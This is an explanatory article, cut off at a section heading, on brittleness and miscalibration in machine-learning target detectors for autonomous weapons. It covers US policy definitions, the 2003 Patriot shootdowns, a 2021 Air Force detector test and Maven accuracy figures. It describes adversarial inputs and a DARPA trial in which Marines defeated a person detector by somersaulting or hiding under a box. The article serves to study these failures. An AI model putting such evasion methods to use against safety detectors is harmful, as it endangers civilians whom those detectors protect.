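# Model Brittleness and Unintended Engagements in Autonomous Weapon Systems: Testing and Approval

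## What brittleness is and how it can lead to an unintended engagement

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon may find its targets with a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from numerical settings fitted to many examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The model is brittle if a very small change in its input can sharply change its output. Two camera images of the same truck that a person could not tell apart may then get different labels, and a wrong label can lead the weapon to use force against something that nobody meant to attack. Test teams try to find out when this could happen, and the officials who approve weapons must decide how much of the risk to accept.

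### The terms in US policy

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above comes from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. It includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input once active. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still automatically find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator decides what to attack.

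Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous therefore depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that a commander sends to attack any tanks of a certain model it finds in a valley is therefore autonomous. Its software selects targets largely by labelling part of an image as that model, so a labelling error is also a target selection error. Semi-autonomous weapons are less exposed to this problem, but it can still affect them. They include homing munitions that lock on after launch, whose users rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. If another object is also within reach, the seeker could mislabel it and the munition could hit it.

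An unintended engagement, as the same glossary defines it, occurs when US forces attack people or things that their commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, and it applies whatever the cause. The Department of Defense lists human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure, and a brittle model is another possible cause. The department adds that minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

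None of these definitions requires machine learning. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the American wording covers purely mechanical weapons and decades-old classes of weapon such as anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors. They add landmines, which fit the wording, although the Directive does not apply to mines. Brittleness is a property of learned models, so it concerns only some autonomous weapons.

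The Directive's wording may also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. Lundgren and Wood's draft, dated November 3, 2026, still uses the 2023 text as its model of the standard definition.

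### One shot, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a commander activates an armed drone over a stretch of road to attack mobile missile launchers inside a marked area during the next hour. A timber truck drives into view.

The drone's camera turns the scene into a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. A target detector, a model that finds and labels possible targets in sensor data, takes in the grid and returns a box around the truck, a label, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models that can recognise soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds in this way to aid human decision-makers. People can easily read too much into the score, because a detector can give a wrong label 0.95, and the number alone doesn't distinguish that label from a correct one.

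The software then compares the score with a decision threshold, which the drone's designers have set at 0.5. If the truck's score for "launcher" is 0.31, the software drops the detection. If it is 0.55, the detection goes to the engagement logic, the set of rules for accepting or rejecting a detected object as a target. The rules require that the label is on the permitted list, the object is inside the area, the hour has not run out, and the detection has lasted for several frames. If every condition holds, the drone releases its missile.

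Several steps on this path can stop a wrong label. The rule about several frames will stop an error that appears in one image and disappears in the next. It is much less effective against errors that persist, which are fairly common because successive images of a truck from nearly the same angle are nearly the same input. The area check tests where an object is, not what it is, so it helps only if the truck is outside the area. A second sensor, such as radar, helps to the extent that its errors have different causes from the camera's.

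People can catch the error too. In a semi-autonomous version of the drone, an operator with a clear picture and enough time would probably recognise a timber truck and decline to select it, but one who sees only a symbol marked "launcher" on a map cannot check the label. An operator supervising the autonomous version can call off the attack, but only if they notice the mistake before the missile arrives.

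Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense also requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, place and other limits its commander and operator intend. This safeguard works when the system can detect the problem, such as a target leaving the permitted area. But if the software confidently mislabels a target, every condition appears to be met, so nothing triggers it to stop or request input.

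False negatives are usually less likely than false positives to cause unintended engagements. A false positive, such as a truck identified as a launcher, can lead the weapon to attack something that is not a target. When the detector misses a real launcher, the drone normally does nothing, though the mission may fail, and people may die if the weapon was there to defend them. The exception is a detector that looks for civilians or protected objects near a target so that the weapon holds its fire. If that detector misses them, the weapon may fire when it should not.

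Designers can trade one type of error for the other by moving the threshold or changing what training penalises. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, illustrates this with a hypothetical detector of chemical agents. If its developers aim only for a high probability of detecting an attack, they will penalise missed attacks heavily in training and false alarms will increase, possibly until the detector is unusable. A weapon's detector trained with the same preference would mistake more trucks for targets.

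### Why a tiny change can tip the decision

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model far simpler than any real detector. Let the image have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness *x* between 0 and 1. The model multiplies every brightness by a weight *w*, which training has fixed, and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

If the score *s* reaches a threshold *T*, the label is "launcher". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The picture of the timber truck scores 0.8 below the threshold.

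Now shift every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. This is one per cent of the brightness range, about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 levels, and few people would notice it. Each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. All of them push the same way, so the score rises by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

and the truck now stands 0.2 above the threshold. If the model converts its score into a confidence with the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(*T* − *s*)), the confidence goes from 0.31 to 0.55, which are the two figures in the drone example.

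Each pixel changes the score only slightly, but these changes add up because there are many pixels and the shifts line up with the weights. If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel. The score would typically change by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the change caused by the harmful shift. Purely random sensor noise of this size would therefore have little effect on the model and would practically never close a gap of 0.8.

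The result can be different when the change follows a pattern. Suppose the whole picture brightens by 0.01. With equal numbers of positive and negative weights, the effects cancel exactly, but with 9,000 positive weights and 1,000 negative ones, the score rises by 8,000 × 0.0001 = 0.8, just enough to reach the threshold. Haze, a lower sun or image compression can alter many pixels in a regular way, and whether the pattern lines up with the weights is partly luck.

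Modern detectors usually use a deep network, which passes the image through many layers of such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step between them. For a small enough change, the network mostly behaves like a linear model, so the example carries over. But its response to any one pixel depends on the rest of the image, so a shift that is harmful for one image may be harmless for another, and doubling the shift need not double the effect. The layers may amplify or damp a disturbance. A small change can also alter a deep network's score greatly, whereas in the linear model the score changes only slightly even when the label flips.

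Computer-vision models are also harder to inspect. A person can read through 10,000 weights and work out the most harmful shift on paper. The Department of Defense notes in the Guidebook that computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, generally with no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the models are meant to solve. Mathematical methods can sometimes bound a network's worst errors, but researchers mostly measure sensitivity by experiment, comparing a model's outputs on an image with its outputs on slightly altered copies.

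### Failures that resemble brittleness

A detector trained on pictures of summer woodland may do badly in snow because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. In this case the change in the input is large and obvious. Brittleness is sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, and it can cause errors even in the conditions the detector was trained on. For example, the detector could misidentify a timber truck on the same road where the training photographs were taken. The Department of Defense's Guidebook lists brittleness separately from generalizability, which concerns performance across varied operating contexts. The remedies also differ, since adding pictures of snow to the training data should help in snow but may not reduce the sensitivity to tiny changes.

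An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. The pixel-by-pixel shift in the linear example would be one, and such a slight alteration succeeds because the model is brittle. An enemy can also use a large alteration, such as a painted pattern or a decoy, against a model that is not especially brittle. A brittle model can err with no enemy involved. An attacker searches for the most harmful change, while ordinary variation produces it only by accident, so testing a model against attacks and testing it in different weather conditions estimate different risks.

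A model's average error rate is a poor guide to its brittleness. Two detectors might each mislabel 2 images in 100, with one failing only on vehicles more than half hidden by trees. The other fails on scattered images with nothing obvious in common, and recovers if the vehicle moves half a metre. A commander could keep the first detector away from woodland but could write no comparable rule for the second. Many machine-learning models fail somewhat like the second detector. The Department of Defense warns that their deviations often follow no predictable statistical distribution.

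### Robust models and robust systems

Technical communities use "robustness", the apparent opposite of brittleness, in two ways, as the Department of Defense observes in the Guidebook. Some mean insensitivity to small changes in input, and others mean worst-case performance that is still acceptable. A system can have one property without the other. A detector that labels every vehicle a launcher is perfectly insensitive to such changes, but it should not be used in a weapon because it misidentifies every truck. If a detector's "launcher" score for a truck varies between 0.05 and 0.4, it is sensitive, but with a threshold of 0.5 it never labels the truck a launcher. Worst-case performance is what matters for a weapon, so from here on "robustness" means acceptable worst-case performance unless otherwise noted.

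A brittle model does not necessarily make a weapon dangerous. Testers can evaluate a model by itself on a computer, but according to the Guidebook, a system is robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the entire mission context, which includes the sensors, the engagement logic and the people. If the drone's designers require five consecutive detections and agreement from a radar, a flipped label may never lead to weapon release. Some designs also add a monitor that hands control to a more dependable fallback when the model appears untrustworthy.

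The protection such layers give is hard to calculate. If a false detection occurs in one frame out of 1,000 and the errors are independent, five in a row would occur about once in 10¹⁵ sequences. If one wrong frame guaranteed that the next four were wrong too, the rate would be about one in 1,000. Real systems fall somewhere between these figures, and testing the model on single images cannot show where. Layers can also create new problems, because interactions among components, or between people and machines, may produce behaviour that nobody designed.

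Evidence about the whole weapon comes mainly from tests. Developmental testing is done during design to characterise a system's capabilities, limits and risks. In operational testing, typical users try out a production-representative system in realistic conditions. Certification is a formal finding by a responsible authority that a system meets a particular requirement, such as safety or airworthiness. Directive 3000.09 requires developmental and operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Department of Defense buys them.

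## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a mobile air-defence system with a radar, a control station in a van, and launchers for guided missiles. Engineers wrote its classification rules by hand, without machine learning, so the brittleness of a learned model played no part in either loss. But both were unintended engagements by a weapon that could fire automatically, and the investigations explain their causes in some detail.

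In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, thinks the mode suited Safeguard much better than Patriot, which operates in lower, more cluttered and ambiguous airspace. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Units began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage every step, and the Army came to rely on it. A Patriot in automatic mode fits the current US definition of an autonomous weapon system, though as a supervised defensive weapon it could be exempt from part of the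 approval process.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar emissions, so the battery appeared to be the target.

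Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

One of the criteria was the lack of a reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers in code. The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, the encrypted form. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this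 as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could contact battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board described the crew's battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew worked largely alone. It thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

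The board says that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement. A delay would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. The crew fired, in compliance with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

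According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command also found that the crew had followed the rules and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another loss. Some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, and whether a failure kills anyone depends on the other factors the board listed, including the classification criteria, the training, and a return route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were.

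### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Units kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone returned the launchers to ready.

Hawley writes that on 2 April electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order led to a launch. The interceptor, a type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, found no missile and locked on to a Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. The precaution adopted after the first shootdown had contributed to the second.

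Central Command's summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary says that two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the command post ordered the launch. The summary does not explain how they made the mistake, whereas Hawley, whose team read documents from the boards of inquiry, gives a mechanism.

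According to the summary, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But if the same interference affected both radars, the second report added very little evidence. Two models trained on similar data can likewise share errors.

### How a rare error becomes an expected one

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war. It counted about 60 Patriot fire units (up to 40 from the US and 22 from four coalition nations) and 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. It put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units "in the millions", enough for even very unlikely failures to cause friendly-fire incidents. The Army counted 54 batteries, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

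The expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of opportunities for error. With a rate of one in a million and two million observations, it is

0.000001 × 2,000,000 = 2

If the errors are independent, the chance of no errors in two million observations is about e⁻², or 14 per cent. If they come in clusters, the expected number is still two, but the chance of having none is higher.

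The error rate here is illustrative because the Board published no measured rate for Patriot. The number of observations is realistic. Sixty units and 41,000 flights give 2.46 million pairings, although no radar could have seen every flight, and each would have seen some aircraft repeatedly.

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them against ballistic missiles, so 18 per cent of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. The share was so high partly because there were few real targets. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles and made the same two errors, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely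 automatic design, but judged such a design poorly suited to the airspace over Iraq.

An average rate can also hide the conditions that cause the errors. Suppose that 2,000 of the two million observations are of aircraft with dead transponders descending towards a battery, and that the software misclassifies one in 1,000 of these and none of the rest. The expected number of errors is still two, and the average is still one in a million. A test using only aircraft with working transponders would never reveal the fault, however long it ran. About 3,000 independent trials in the dangerous condition would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it.

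### The fixes and their tests

The Army had some warning before the war. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 field evaluation and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in an April 2002 exercise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley adds that a series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct the problem or teach operators about it. It assumed operators would compensate for the software's errors but never tested whether they could.

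After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that war. In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed improvements including satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software to better identify and classify aircraft. The British recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

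The Army tested a major software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, in 2006 and early 2007. It also tried out an enlarged command post meant to give the people authorising a shot a better picture of the airspace. Hawley, whose team evaluated how the soldiers performed, reports that friendly-fire engagements like those of 2003, and the conditions that produce them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The soldiers were also inadequately trained, which made it hard to tell system faults from inexperience.

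The test could not reproduce some important features of the 2003 incidents. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the 2007 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, notes that the Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. The F/A-18 incident had involved two batteries and a command post reinforcing one another's mistake. The Army's simulators also lacked IFF, which the office was still asking it to add, so they could not recreate the Tornado's silent transponder. The office did find that Patriot worked markedly better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002.

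Some of the gaps lasted for years. In its 2013 assessment the same office, DOT&E, said that in three successive software tests, training had not prepared operators for complex engagements. It again asked for exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types, and for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, the kind of threat the crew had mistaken the Tornado for. By 2017, Hawley writes, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and included cases like those of 2003 in its training. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the test script.

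A test can find a serious problem without preventing approval, partly for institutional reasons. Hawley explains that the Army's independent evaluator could require the programme office to plan repairs to hardware and software, but could not require the same of the training commands. His team also came under heavy pressure to support the release of the 2006 software on the promise of later fixes.

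Crews with better information can still shoot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. Cruisers of its class have a combat information centre that resembled the enlarged Patriot command post. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that a Navy investigation found the crew had mistaken friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several causes, and the added stress on the crew after an attack from Yemen came earlier than expected.

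Friendly fire also occurs outside automated air defences. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, in what the military called "incorrect targeting". The investigation is still under way. The Patriot cases show how automation contributed to two losses, but they cannot show whether crews working without it would have made fewer mistakes.

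### Hand-written rules and learned models

Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. This is broader than sensitivity to very small changes in input. The Tornado was making an ordinary descent, but the criteria for identifying missiles were wide enough to include it.

Hand-written rules can still change their output abruptly. A rule that requires a descent steeper than a fixed angle will give different labels to two nearly identical flight paths on either side of that angle. But engineers can read the angle in the code. Before the war, someone with access to the criteria and the published return route for Ali Al Salem could have checked whether a friendly aircraft on that route would be classified as a missile if its transponder failed. Engineers could then have narrowed the criteria and worked out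 which other tracks the change would affect.

A learned detector has no comparable list of criteria. Its developers can add pictures of the objects it got wrong and retrain it, but retraining adjusts many weights together and may introduce errors on objects it used to label correctly, so they then have to retest it on much more than the original failure. They can also add hand-written limits, such as a ban on firing along friendly return routes. These limits are easy to inspect but do not correct the model.

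Readable rules are an advantage, but a limited one. Reading the classification criteria would not have revealed that an order to make launchers ready would fire a missile. The launch resulted from the combination of the operating mode, the standby procedure and what the director believed about both. A weapon with a learned detector can fail through the same kind of interaction, and its operators, too, can trust a label without good reason.

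Operators may also find a learned detector's label harder to question. Patriot trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. If the classification follows hand-written criteria, an operator can compare the track's speed, course and IFF response with what the rule requires, but a learned detector's confidence score gives the operator nothing comparable to check.

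## The Air Force target-recognition test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence and surveillance official, told a defence intelligence conference about a test in which a learned detector's confidence was far higher than its accuracy. DVIDS's *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks DoDIIS21* (2021) dates his remarks to 6 December. The main account of the test is Defense One's news report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

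The Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well with a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with this sensor, but it estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. This overconfidence worried him more than the low accuracy. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and didn't think the Air Force should stop pursuing such software.

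### What the two figures leave open

Defense One's report gives no sample size, and the two figures are hard to interpret without one. If the program got 5 images right out of 20, its true accuracy in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. With 250 right out of 1,000, the range would be about 22 to 28 per cent.

It is also unclear what Simpson meant by accuracy. If the program found 25 of 100 real missiles and raised no false alarms, a weapon using it would miss most of its targets but would rarely attack the wrong thing. If it reported 100 missiles and only 25 were real, 75 of the weapon's targets would be wrong. The 90 per cent could be either the program's average confidence score or the share of images on which it was confident.

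The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. To separate their effects, testers would have to try all eight combinations of old and new conditions, and Simpson described only two. The result therefore cannot show which change reduced accuracy, or how accurate Air Force detectors were in general. In March 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a change of data, not a field trial.

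### Why the program failed on the new view

Defense One called the change a "subtle tweak" and the result "brittle AI", though the second term does not appear in the remarks it quotes from Simpson. It took its definition from Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. The program was brittle in that sense, but its failure was due to distribution shift much more than sensitivity to tiny changes. A missile looks very different from the side than from above, and a person would notice the change at once.

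Such a shift can do so much harm because of how models are trained. Developers adjust a model's weights to minimize its average error on the training pictures. If none of those pictures shows a missile from above, two sets of weights that give the same answers on oblique views count as equally good in training, even if they give different answers on every overhead view.

A few overhead pictures in the training data may not be enough to teach a model to recognise targets from above. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training pictures come from overhead and the model gets all 100 wrong. It could still be 99 per cent accurate overall, and testers would notice the problem only if they scored the overhead pictures separately.

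The obvious remedy is to add data from the missing views. Cummings points out that developers of driverless cars do this routinely, whereas armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little of any other kind. Russian missiles are also harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians are. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images generated from real ones, though a model may then learn features that real images lack. If the data are unavailable, commanders can restrict the weapon to the sensors and angles that its training covered, and reviewers can check that coverage before approval.

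Neither step would do much about sensitivity to tiny changes, which developers have to measure separately by altering images slightly.

### Confidence and calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For every score *p*,

P(label is correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Of 100 detections scored at 0.9, about 90 should therefore be correct. If only 25 are, the gap is 90 − 25 = 65 percentage points. Simpson's figures imply this gap if 90 per cent was the average score and 25 per cent was the share of correct detections.

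Suppose the designers of an armed drone will accept one wrong label in ten, so they let it fire only on detections scored at 0.9 or more. With a calibrated detector, no more than about 10 of every 100 detections that pass this threshold would be wrong, but a 65-point gap between confidence and accuracy would raise that number to 75.

Raising the threshold helps only if correct detections tend to score higher than wrong ones. Suppose 200 detections pass a threshold of 0.9, 50 of them correct and 150 wrong, and both groups have the same distribution of scores. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might remove half of each group, leaving 25 correct and 75 wrong. The drone would fire half as often, but three-quarters of its shots would still be at the wrong object. Requiring several detections in a row would not help much either, because the view stays unfamiliar from frame to frame.

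A model can be this confident about an unfamiliar picture because it calculates its confidence from the same score as its label. In the linear model described earlier, any picture that scores 2.2 above the threshold gets a confidence of 0.90. The formula has no term for how closely the picture resembles the training pictures.

Calibration can also fail when the mix of objects changes, even if every object looks just as it did in training. A detector might report 90 per cent of missile launchers and 10 per cent of trucks as launchers, always with a score of 0.9. On a test set of 100 launchers and 100 trucks, it would make 90 correct reports and 10 false ones, so the score would be accurate. On a road with 10 launchers and 270 trucks, it would make 9 correct reports and 27 false ones, so only 25 per cent would be correct. As with Patriot in 2003, most of the errors come from the large number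 of objects that are not targets.

Testers can correct the scores if they have labelled pictures from the new conditions. They might find that detections scored 0.9 are correct only 25% of the time in those conditions and rescale the score to 0.25, at which the drone would not fire. Rescaling does not make the detector better at recognising launchers, and the correction is reliable only in conditions like those the testers sampled.

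### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

A trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, produced missed detections rather than false ones. The system came from Squad X, a programme to give infantry squads AI and robots to help them understand their surroundings. DARPA (2019) described work with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, when Lieutenant Colonel Phil Root managed the programme. Root later recounted the trial to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

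Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach a robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, and one held up a stripped fir tree. The training data showed people walking, so the Marines deliberately created a distribution shift by approaching in other ways.

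Eight attempts is a small sample, but the system missed all eight Marines. If it had had a 31 per cent chance of detecting each one independently, this would have happened only about one time in twenty. The attempts were not independent, however, because two Marines shared a box. The trial also did not measure how well the system detected people who were not trying to fool it.

Such misses would be most dangerous in a weapon that relies on a person detector to hold its fire near civilians. A detector that has learned only what walking people look like may miss a family crouching under a blanket, and a confidence threshold can't prevent this because there is no detection to score.

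Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. That result and the Air Force test are both now too old to be evidence about current detectors.

### Where the Maven figures come from

The most often quoted accuracy figures for a system in actual use are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence and suggests targets to people. According to Air Force Times, Maven is roughly 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

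Those numbers come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Secondary accounts differ on whether the task was to identify various objects or only tanks, and whether the lowest figure covers all bad conditions or only snow. They do not explain how the testers counted false alarms, so the figures cannot be converted into a rate of wrong targets.

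Other figures for Maven vary widely with the task and the place. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, a week into the first combat trials. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The problems in both the Philippines and Ukraine were distribution shifts, and the Pentagon treated them that way. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes teams gathering new satellite images and having the algorithms retrained overnight, after which the algorithms began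 to find Russian equipment.

Retraining did not remove the false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, it would make 1,000 false detections over 100 square kilometres. If the area held 50 real vehicles and Maven found them all, fewer than 5 per cent of its detections would be correct. Analysts can discard the false ones, but an autonomous weapon searching the same area would have to do so by itself.

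A military that uses such a system can also hit the wrong target for reasons other than a recognition error. A US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Air Force Times cites preliminary findings that point to outdated intelligence about the site.

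A policy report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished in June 2025 found that the Pentagon did not appear to be developing systematic tools to measure and predict the accuracy of its algorithms, so better public accuracy figures may be slow to appear.

### Drones in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent numbers come from Ukraine and measure strike success rather than target recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Much of the gain comes from drones that keep flying towards the target when jamming cuts the operator's link. A drone can do that well and still be poor at telling a tank from a tractor. According to Trench Art,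 this kind of guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to larger fixed-wing ones in 2026.

The evidence on recognition itself is thinner and partly contradictory. CSIS reports that drones can now recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and that the software counters decoys and camouflage if developers keep updating it with new data. But Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator, to protect civilians. According to an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, a drone could find and engage a target alone, but Ukrainian forces did not yet trust the technology enough to allow it.

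Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the US drones described in the book, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. This was partly because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to different drones. Manson added that some planners would accept weaker recognition at sea if civilian ships had had time to leave the area. False detections would then be less dangerous because the weapon would encounter fewer civilian ships, though the detector itself would be no better.

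On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had sent it towards the station, and on the last stretch it selected a target using software trained to recognise propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which cites the same investigation.

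The drone missed its target because it failed to get around a building, so the deaths are not evidence that the software misidentified an object. Researchers who examined a computer module from such drones found code listing the kinds of object the software could attack. The list does not show how often the software mistakes other things for those objects.

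## Experiments that measure a target detector's sensitivity to small changes

The Air Force changed several things at once in its 2021 test, whereas laboratory researchers alter an image in one known way and compare the model's output before and after. Most of their tests are digital, meaning they alter the image file after the camera has recorded the scene. In a physical test, they alter the scene and photograph it again. Physical tests are slower and cost more, but their results include the effects of light, distance and the camera on the alteration.

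The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections, especially confident ones. Labelling a truck as a missile launcher lowers the score, but so does missing a launcher. A fall in mAP is therefore evidence of sensitivity, but it cannot be converted into a rate of wrong targets.

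### Noise, blur, haze and compression

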